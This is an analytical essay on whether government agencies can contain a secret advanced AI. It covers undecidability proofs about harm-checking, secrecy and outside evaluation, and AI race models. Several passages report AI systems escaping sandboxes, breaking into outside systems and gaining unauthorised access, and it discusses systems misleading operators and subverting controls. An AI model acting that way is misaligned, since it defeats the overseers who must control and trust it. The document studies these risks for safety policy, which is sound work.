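Suppose an agency's system only writes intelligence assessments, and runs in a locked building with no outside connection. Every morning it goes through intercepted messages and satellite images, and an analyst takes a two-page printout of its assessment to a minister. One day the minister reads that troop movements in a neighbouring country are probably preparations for an attack, and she puts the army on alert. The neighbour notices the alert and calls up its reserves. The system's assessment has led to military preparations in two countries, even though the system never sent a signal out of the building.

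The agency built the system to influence decisions like the minister's, and there would be no reason to pay for assessments that nobody acted on. Assessments by human analysts already have large effects. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and within two weeks Congress had authorised war. The judgement was wrong, and although it was far from the only reason for the vote, supporters of the war relied on it heavily.

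A false assessment could come from an ordinary mistake, or from training that rewarded something other than accuracy, such as impressing readers. The minister would struggle to spot either, because the system is most useful when it draws on more material than any analyst could read.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes confinement as a trade-off between security and usefulness. Operators who seal a machine off completely lose its benefits, but any channel for its answers carries some risk. The paper mentions a proposal to allow only yes-or-no answers. This would leave much less room for persuasion, but if a minister asked whether a neighbouring country was about to attack, a "yes" would still put the army on alert.

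They also cite a role-playing experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. One person plays the machine and tries to talk another into releasing it, using only typed messages. Yudkowsky reported winning some of these games. The games are weak evidence about how agencies would fare, because there were few of them, he kept the transcripts private, and the players had little to lose. An officer who could go to prison would probably be harder to persuade.

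### Why no perfect harm-checker exists

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no checker could perfectly predict in advance whether a system will do harm. They call a superintelligent machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and always returns the correct answer to whether running R on D will harm humans.

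Their proof depends on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this for every program. If a perfect halting-checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and run the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. It would then loop forever if the answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". When given its own text, the contrary program would do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted, so a perfect halting-checker cannot exist.

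Alfonseca and colleagues carried this result over to harm with a program they call HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. It does something that harms people.

The sealed run can't hurt anyone, and the program reaches the harmful step only if the sealed run finishes. So:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.

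Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, they would put it into the first step and check whether the whole program was harmful. The halting problem has no general solution, so nobody can build a perfect harm-checker.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program of a few lines that a perfect checker could classify only by settling Goldbach's conjecture. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture holds that there is no such number. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

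To extend this proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the world. Predicting whether the machine will do harm would then require solving every case of the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

### What the theorem leaves open

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepted the mathematics but pointed out that it rules out a single procedure that works for every possible program, whereas engineers want to know about a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement,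 but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

CSER also questioned the assumption about superintelligence. It argued that a person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, yet we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. It added that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but conceded that complex systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

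The proof also depends on its definition of "containable", which requires a strategy to stop harmful actions and allow all others. Without the second requirement the proof fails, because a checker that rejects every program never lets harm through and is trivial to write. A useful checker would reject any program it could not show to be safe and still accept enough programs to be worth having. It would reject every version of HaltHarm, including those that would never reach the harmful step, but an agency would lose nothing as a result.

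Pérez-Acle showed that a cautious test of this kind, which accepts a program only on evidence that a machine can check and never accepts a forbidden one, must leave out infinitely many safe programs. This is because watching a program for long enough will reveal any rule it breaks, but can't prove that it will never break one. The test can still do its job if it accepts every program the operators need. The difficult cases also seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and among those whose behaviour could be settled, 128 steps of watching were enough to catch every one that performed the forbidden action. This result is only mildly reassuring, because random programs are a poor guide to what a capable system might write on purpose.

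A developer can also try to prove that one particular program is safe, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. The symbols in the title distinguish a claim about every case (Π₁) from a claim that some case exists (Σ₁). Safety is a claim about every input and every step, so no list of passed tests can establish it, though a single failure refutes it. A proof can cover every case at once if the developer finds a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the harm. Such a property guarantees that the harm never happens, however long the program runs.

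Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem doesn't apply to them. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> possible states, and in principle someone could check them all. But 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a real machine has billions of bits. Kang and Kim therefore treat proof as the only way to establish that a real system is safe.

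Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed building AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensuring that they always halt, so that checking the result is possible in principle. They acknowledged that the check might take far too long. It also requires a function that judges whether an output is acceptable, and they considered writing that function the main practical difficulty.

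For the assessment-writing system, that difficulty would arise long before Turing's limit did. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program must never do. "Never write to this disk" can be stated exactly, but nobody knows how to do that for "never mislead the minister in a way that could start a war". The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a perfect definition of harm already exists.

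Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of these replies. They argued that restricting the system to programs that people can verify would defeat the purpose of a machine meant to solve society's hardest problems, and that approximate checks would at best leave a small but positive rate of error. Later papers have restated or extended the limit:

- *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a check covering an unlimited range of situations can't be perfect, while a check covering a limited range guarantees nothing outside it.
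- *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends the result to AI systems that people use to check other programs for harmful behaviour.
- Kang and Kim prove that adding a better statistical model to a checker, to suggest where it should look, doesn't remove the limit.

These results rule out an absolute guarantee for a fully general system. They don't give a probability of failure, and they would hold even for a system that never did any harm. Governments run reactors and store nuclear weapons without absolute guarantees, so the lack of one is a rather weak reason to expect an agency project to fail. The theorem is also about predicting what a program will do. A machine with no connection to a missile can't launch it, whatever program it runs, so an agency that can't predict its system may still be able to contain it through physical isolation.

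### What the events of 2026 show about the walls

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos, the Anthropic model the NSA was using, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to General Rudd, the head of the NSA. Twelve days later an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

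The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) noted that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody was claiming a real breach. Warner cited the test to argue for mandatory evaluation of frontier models before release.

Warner was repeating what someone had told him, and the correction comes from one anonymous official. But in both accounts, the model very quickly found weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems. An agency project would probably run a model at least as capable on the same kind of network. The test is therefore a good reason to doubt that clearances, guards and separation from the internet make a network secure.

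The test is much weaker evidence that a model would get out. The testers had set Mythos to look for flaws, and finding them on request doesn't show that a model tends to leave the machines it runs on. Neither account covers how serious the flaws were or whether any opened a route out of the classified networks. A flaw that exposes one secret machine to another is bad, but it may not connect either to the outside world. The test also gave the agencies a list of things to repair.

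Avoiding Mythos would not remove the danger. Finley reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had told the government in writing that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Booth also reported that OpenAI had shut down another internal deployment after it escaped the software sandbox meant to contain it, and that Anthropic had found Mythos gaining unauthorised access during internal use.

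Developers have now seen capable systems find gaps in the limits around them, which was once a prediction. But this happened at companies, in software enclosures called sandboxes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, used to audit high-risk systems such as those inside nuclear power plants. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the nuclear industry's idea of safety is very different from that of big technology companies. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet, and an agency could do the same with its AI.

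### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious failure of confinement. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one. The chance that the project gets through ten years without a failure is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure in a decade is about 18 per cent. If five states each run such a project, the chance that all five get through the decade without a failure is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them fails is about 64 per cent.

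If one of the five governments gave up its project and the other four carried on as before, the figure would fall to about 55 per cent. So a government could reduce the total risk somewhat by abstaining, even if no others followed, provided they did not become less careful as a result.

The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Separate projects may use the same chips, software and training methods, and a state that steals a model also gets its faults. Even isolated networks share software with the outside world. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network went down in November 2026 and that the director of national intelligence linked the outage to repairs to PHP, software that many ordinary websites use. The outage was not a failure to confine an AI system, but if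 several agencies depend on the same code, one flaw could weaken all their projects.

If the five projects were so alike that they always failed together, the chance of any failure over ten years would drop back to 18 per cent, but a failure would then involve all five. Uncertainty about the failure rate also lowers the chance of at least one failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that confinement works perfectly for every project and a 50 per cent chance that every project has a 4 per cent yearly risk of failure. The average yearly risk is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one failure among the five over ten years is about 44 per cent instead of 64.

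The yearly risk would also change. It falls as staff learn from near misses and repair the flaws they find, but it probably rises as models become more capable. Failures could vary in severity, since operators might notice a breach within the hour or might never regain control of the system.

### What agencies do better than companies

If an agency could cut the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the ten-year risk would fall from 18 per cent to about 5 per cent for one project, and from 64 per cent to about 22 per cent for five. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show how much the risk depends on whether agencies are more careful than companies.

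Government agencies' clearest advantage is that they can keep a model off the internet, which makes it harder for the system to escape and for thieves to break in. Isolation is never complete, because data and software updates have to go in and reports have to come out. In 2008 a malicious program got onto the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon took about fourteen months to remove it. A system that writes assessments can work in a sealed building, but one that carries out hacking operations has to reach foreign networks, so an agency would have to give up some isolation for one of the most dangerous uses.

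Agencies also have cleared staff, who are used to strict rules about what may leave a room and can go to prison for breaking them. This should help with limits on communication. But clearance investigators look for things like debts, foreign ties and dishonesty, and learn little about how readily someone would believe a well-written report. Clearances also don't make people careful. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, received a fatal dose of radiation while stacking metal bricks by hand around a plutonium core. Nine months later his colleague Louis Slotin received a fatal dose from the same core, also while working by hand. The laboratory switched from doing such experiments by hand to using remote-controlled equipment only after the second accident.

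The laboratory could at least switch off its system as soon as it decided to, because a commander can order staff to do it without losing customers or answering to shareholders. Governments can also make companies switch off their systems. Finley reported that Anthropic disabled its newest models for all customers to comply with the export controls of June 2026.

The authority to stop helps only if someone notices a problem and is willing to act. Few outsiders can look for problems in a secret project, so its own staff have to find them. The staff may also come to depend on the system. An agency that relied on it for warning of an attack would be very reluctant to switch it off during a crisis, when a false assessment could do the most harm.

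## What secrecy does to safety checks

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in 2025 that secret training is dangerous even if nobody steals anything, because it lacks outside checks (*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, AI Futures Project).

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that gap while they used the system to automate their own research, because publicity could cause a backlash, spur competitors or get the project shut down. He also expected them to bring in the White House, because a president who already knew the secret would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. He was describing a company with government partners, but his reasoning applies at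 least as well to a project run by a government agency.

In a secret program, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group would read their reports and decide what to do. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information.

The insiders would also share an interest in going ahead. Suppose the staff could retrain a system so that they could follow its reasoning, but the retraining would be expensive and would make the system less capable. The system seems to behave well, and the people deciding would like to believe that they haven't been taking huge risks, so they will be tempted to skip the retraining.

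Kokotajlo distinguished ordinary faults from faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its operators and has wide access, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thought hurried, secret development would most likely produce a system that its owners wrongly believed to be safe.

Small groups can keep secrets more easily, but they are more likely to miss faults. Suppose each reviewer independently has a one in a thousand chance of spotting a particular flaw. A group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it, a group of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance, and a group of 10,000 is almost certain to catch it. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so adding more of them helps less than in this example, and a skilled team with full access may do better than a larger group without that access.

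If the system turned out to be safe, the same small group would control it. They could use it to take over the government or, less drastically, ask it how to avoid prosecution for their earlier reckless decisions. Kokotajlo also doubted that secrecy would hide an American project from rivals. He expected the Chinese government to learn of it whether or not the American public did, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project before Congress did.

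He had once believed nearly the opposite. He thought openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power, so the best protection was for responsible people to win instead. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also decided he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, which would tempt even well-meaning people to abuse it.

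Kokotajlo instead proposed a compromise in which developers would keep the weights secure but tell the public what their best systems can do. They would publish a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and let employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company uses internally. He was less sure of these policies than of the argument behind them, and he accepted that some bad actors would learn things sooner.

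### The case for secrecy

If ten thousand researchers had access to a model, some could use it to work on weapons, and a foreign laboratory could recruit others to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Monitoring would catch some of this, and a researcher who can ask only a limited number of questions can't extract much. But a published score can help a rival even if nobody misuses the model. The rival learns that the result is possible, and investors or ministers may then agree to fund an attempt. In at least one mathematical model of an AI race, developers who know more about each other's progress take more risks.

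Kokotajlo replies that rivals will already know. That is plausible for the existence of a large project but much less so for its methods. Britain's codebreakers and America's stealth engineers, for example, kept important secrets for years. His argument is stronger for safety cases, because reading why a developer thinks its model won't deceive anyone would do little to speed up a rival. A government could therefore publish much of its safety reasoning and still withhold its training methods, though some safety evidence would reveal what the system can do.

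Defenders of secrecy can also say that a secret project in a democracy still has outside checks, because inspectors, judges and legislators can see classified work.

American inspectors general can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. The defence secretary and the director of the CIA can each block their own inspector's inquiries on national security grounds, but must tell Congress when they do. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers these inspectors and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, a useful foundation, but thinks it unlikely that either has the deep technical expertise to test how an AGI project manages risk. New Zealand's intelligence inspector has at least proposed, in its 2023/24 work programme, to review how the country's intelligence agencies use AI or plan to,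 according to IGIS's *Global AI frameworks and regulation*.

A judge overseeing a secret program can depend heavily on the agency's own description of it, as the court that supervises American intelligence surveillance did. In 2006 the court let the NSA collect telephone records in bulk, on condition that analysts searched only for numbers they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, most of which had not met that standard. By then the judges had relied on a false description of the program for more than two years. The agency said nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The court acted once it knew, and since 2015 it has been able to call on outside advisers, including technical ones.

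Legislators have the broadest authority over secret programmes but often get the least help in evaluating them. When Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of a secret NSA surveillance programme in 2003, he could not consult his staff about it. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme fully.

The UK's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine frontier models. A government could give their staff security clearances to examine secret models too, but it would also have to give them the power to inspect an agency even if it objected.

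### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). The wind carried them over a residential and industrial district in the south of the city, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory was part of a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, after the United States had given up its own programme.

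Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without a replacement. He had heard this from others. By his account, the laboratory's staff found the mistake within hours, and its commanders did not warn the city.

Doctors had to identify the disease themselves, and an autopsy pointed to anthrax about eight days after the release. Officials then organised vaccinations and had buildings washed. But they told residents that the source was infected meat, and police confiscated meat at checkpoints. Some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear, so an honest warning on the first day would probably have saved lives.

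The KGB took away hospital records. Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and in 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government to explain. It blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet health officials repeated this explanation to American scientists. Several of them found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who later helped disprove it.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies. These showed damage deep in the chest that comes from inhaling anthrax, not from eating it. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin went to the city with a team that summer, interviewed families and plotted where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked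 in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along it. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the leak.

After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, secrecy delayed treatment, misdirected the response and kept other laboratories from learning anything. Secrecy probably did not cause the leak, since a fatal accident also happened at the University of Birmingham, which had no secret programme. Smallpox infected and killed a medical photographer there in 1978. The British government held an inquiry and published its report within two years, and many laboratories around the world gave up their stocks of the virus.

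The case only partly supports Kokotajlo's claim about what rivals learn. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it, and the weapons programme continued for more than a decade. The Soviet Union had no free press or independent legislature, so a similar cover-up would be harder in a democracy. But an AI failure might be easier to hide, because a system that misled its users would leave no cluster of patients for a pathologist to find.

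### Exemptions from the rules on AI

Many laws that require companies to document and test their AI don't fully apply to security agencies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties under the Act, so an agency that buys the model benefits from the checks the company has to do. But the Act would require no checks on a model that an agency trained only for its own secret work.

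American policy has treated security agencies separately. The White House's April 2025 rules on federal use of AI don't cover national security systems. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for those systems prohibited a few uses, such as removing human control over the launch of nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the assessments if they would seriously impede critical operations.

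*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, found that Britain's intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and with few guardrails. It also found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on their surveillance, has serious gaps. Privacy International had to infer much of what the agencies do from limited public information and from practice abroad, so its account of how they use AI is less certain than its account of the law.

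According to the ICO, Britain's data regulator, an organisation that relies on the national security exemption still needs a lawful basis for using personal data and must link each use of the exemption to a specific security need. Judges have had to approve the intelligence agencies' use of bulk personal datasets, which mostly cover people of no intelligence interest. In 2023, Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI* reported that the agencies wanted looser rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. Parliament gave them a lighter procedure the following year.

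These British safeguards mostly protect people whose data the agencies hold. A judge who approves a dataset doesn't assess whether a model trained on it would deceive its operators or escape from its building. An agency could obey every one of these privacy rules without anyone outside it checking for the dangers Kokotajlo described.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, the companies were becoming more open to outside checks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier AI, were getting "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators began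 working inside the company, which could not veto their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much the public could learn from this arrangement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which is right.

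In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a modest example of what Kokotajlo expected from outside scrutiny.

Deeper access seems to have come with heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report.

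OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. A team of six will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication rules quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

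Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

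Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Its full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Every model in an agency project would be internal, so under the same terms the public would see none of the results. Confidential reporting could still work if the agency cleared a few outside evaluators and had them report to the legislature's intelligence committee, which would get the technical help that Rockefeller lacked. But the agency would have some influence over the evaluators if it could withdraw their clearances.

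Another problem with relying on a few cleared experts is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Good results on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. She argues that people can't develop safety standards from private judgements. An agency could borrow methods researchers had developed on public models, but only the agency would know if those methods failed on its secret model.

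### Safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how the US government could reduce the risks if it took direct control of AGI development. She took no position on whether it should. She announced four priorities but listed three: keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as intended, keep open the option of stopping, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then proposed seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts.

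Most of the first two features, information escalation and pause protocols, could work in complete secrecy. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any technical employee could halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

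The staff would also have to present a safety case before training a model, before using it internally and before giving it more access. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She sees an advantage in a single project, because rival companies could no longer undercut its safety thresholds. Foreign rivals still could, and a government that built the project to beat them would be under pressure to lower the thresholds.

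Another of the seven plans, for automated research, is also compatible with secrecy but needs many more people. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours reviewing it. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. A secret project with a few dozen cleared reviewers would reach that limit early.

Board oversight would be hard to keep fully secret. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts, empowered by Congress to forbid training or using an AI model. It would be partly modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation. The board could meet in private, but Congress would have to create it by law and the Senate would probably question the nominees in public, so people would know that the project existed. She also suggests a special inspector general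 for audits and a separate team to monitor risk by estimating the chance of catastrophe. Both could do classified work, but they would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the project.

The verification project could be largely open. Its researchers, perhaps based at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. They would not need to see the secret models, so they could hold lower clearances and work with foreigners. American and Soviet scientists similarly worked together in 1988 to test methods for measuring nuclear explosions.

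The last feature is a geopolitics division, which would track foreign progress and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to be separate from the teams building AGI, so that they can't exaggerate a rival's progress to justify their own speed. Intelligence agencies already do this kind of work in secret. But one crisis she lists is an American pause after the discovery of a catastrophic risk. She wants the United States to then tell China that it has stopped and, ideally, show evidence of the danger. A government that had denied having a project would first have to admit that it had lied, and then persuade China that the pause and the danger were real.

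## Mathematical models of racing and safety

The argument's last two premises are that rivals carry on when one government drops out of a race, and that developers in a race cut safety investment. Economists and political scientists have been testing both with mathematical models since at least 2013. These models can show what has to be true for the premises to hold, but not how much safety real governments would give up, because modellers choose the numbers. In several models, a developer that drops out changes its rivals' behaviour considerably.

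### A race between teams of different ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and most later models start from it.

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner switches on its system, which works with probability *s*. Otherwise, there is a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

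A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. On average, the winner therefore gets *s* and each loser gets (1 − *e*)*s*.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. It would then get almost *s* − *D*, instead of the (1 − *e*)*s* it gets from losing. Undercutting the leader pays if

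*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 it chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 per cent. The runner-up's expected payoff from losing is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It can't do better by lowering its own safety to win, because it would need a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.2.

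The runner-up never builds anything in this model, so all the danger comes from the precautions the leader skips to stay ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) looks at the trailing side, modeling states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. One that is close behind and very hostile cuts corners on safety in the hope of getting ahead.

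### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues set each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the leader's advantage tends to shrink as teams are added. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

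They also compared three levels of knowledge. The teams might know nobody's capability, including their own, or each might know only its own, or all might know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 0.4, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

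Complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge of them. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader takes risks if it sees a strong rival just behind. But public knowledge also lets a leader take fewer risks when it is well ahead. In the last row, where enmity is low and ability matters little, this benefit outweighs the added danger, so public knowledge is safer than private.

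Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be a weak one.

### Leaving the race

Armstrong and colleagues did not ask what happens if a team quits, so the calculation below is this report's inference from their model.

Suppose there are two teams, all capabilities are public, the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader stays in the race, it chooses *s* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and gets 0.2, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If it quits, its rival has no competitor and therefore no reason to skip precautions, so the rival chooses *s* = 1 and there is no disaster. The leader does better by quitting, because it then gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

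With two teams, the leader does better by quitting when 1 − *e* is greater than *D*/*e*, which is the same as *D* being less than *e*(1 − *e*). That product is never more than 0.25, so a leader that is ahead by more than 0.25 should always stay.

The result depends on enmity being moderate. At *e* = 1 the leader gets 0.1 from staying and nothing from quitting, so it stays and accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A government that regards a rival's success as the end of its own country is in this position.

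It also depends on there being only two teams. Suppose a third team is 0.1 behind the second, and enmity is 0.5 again. If the leader quits, the second team leads the remaining race by 0.1, so it chooses *s* = 0.2. The chance of disaster is still 80 per cent, and the team that quit gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, half of what it would have got by staying. Quitting would leave it better off only if the second team were more than 0.2 ahead of the third.

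The trailing team has even less reason to stay in a two-team race. At *e* = 0.5, it gets 0.1 by staying and 0.5 by quitting. At *e* = 1, it gets nothing either way, so it could remove the whole danger by quitting without losing anything. But the remaining team gets 1, so each team would much rather the other quit, and both may stay in the race.

Even between two moderately hostile states, the leader should quit the race only if the rival is able to make its system safe. If the best safety anyone can achieve is 0.3, the leader gets only 0.15 by quitting and should stay in the race. The rival also has to believe that the leader has really stopped, because if it suspected a trick, it would keep cutting corners on safety.

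### Developers who copy success

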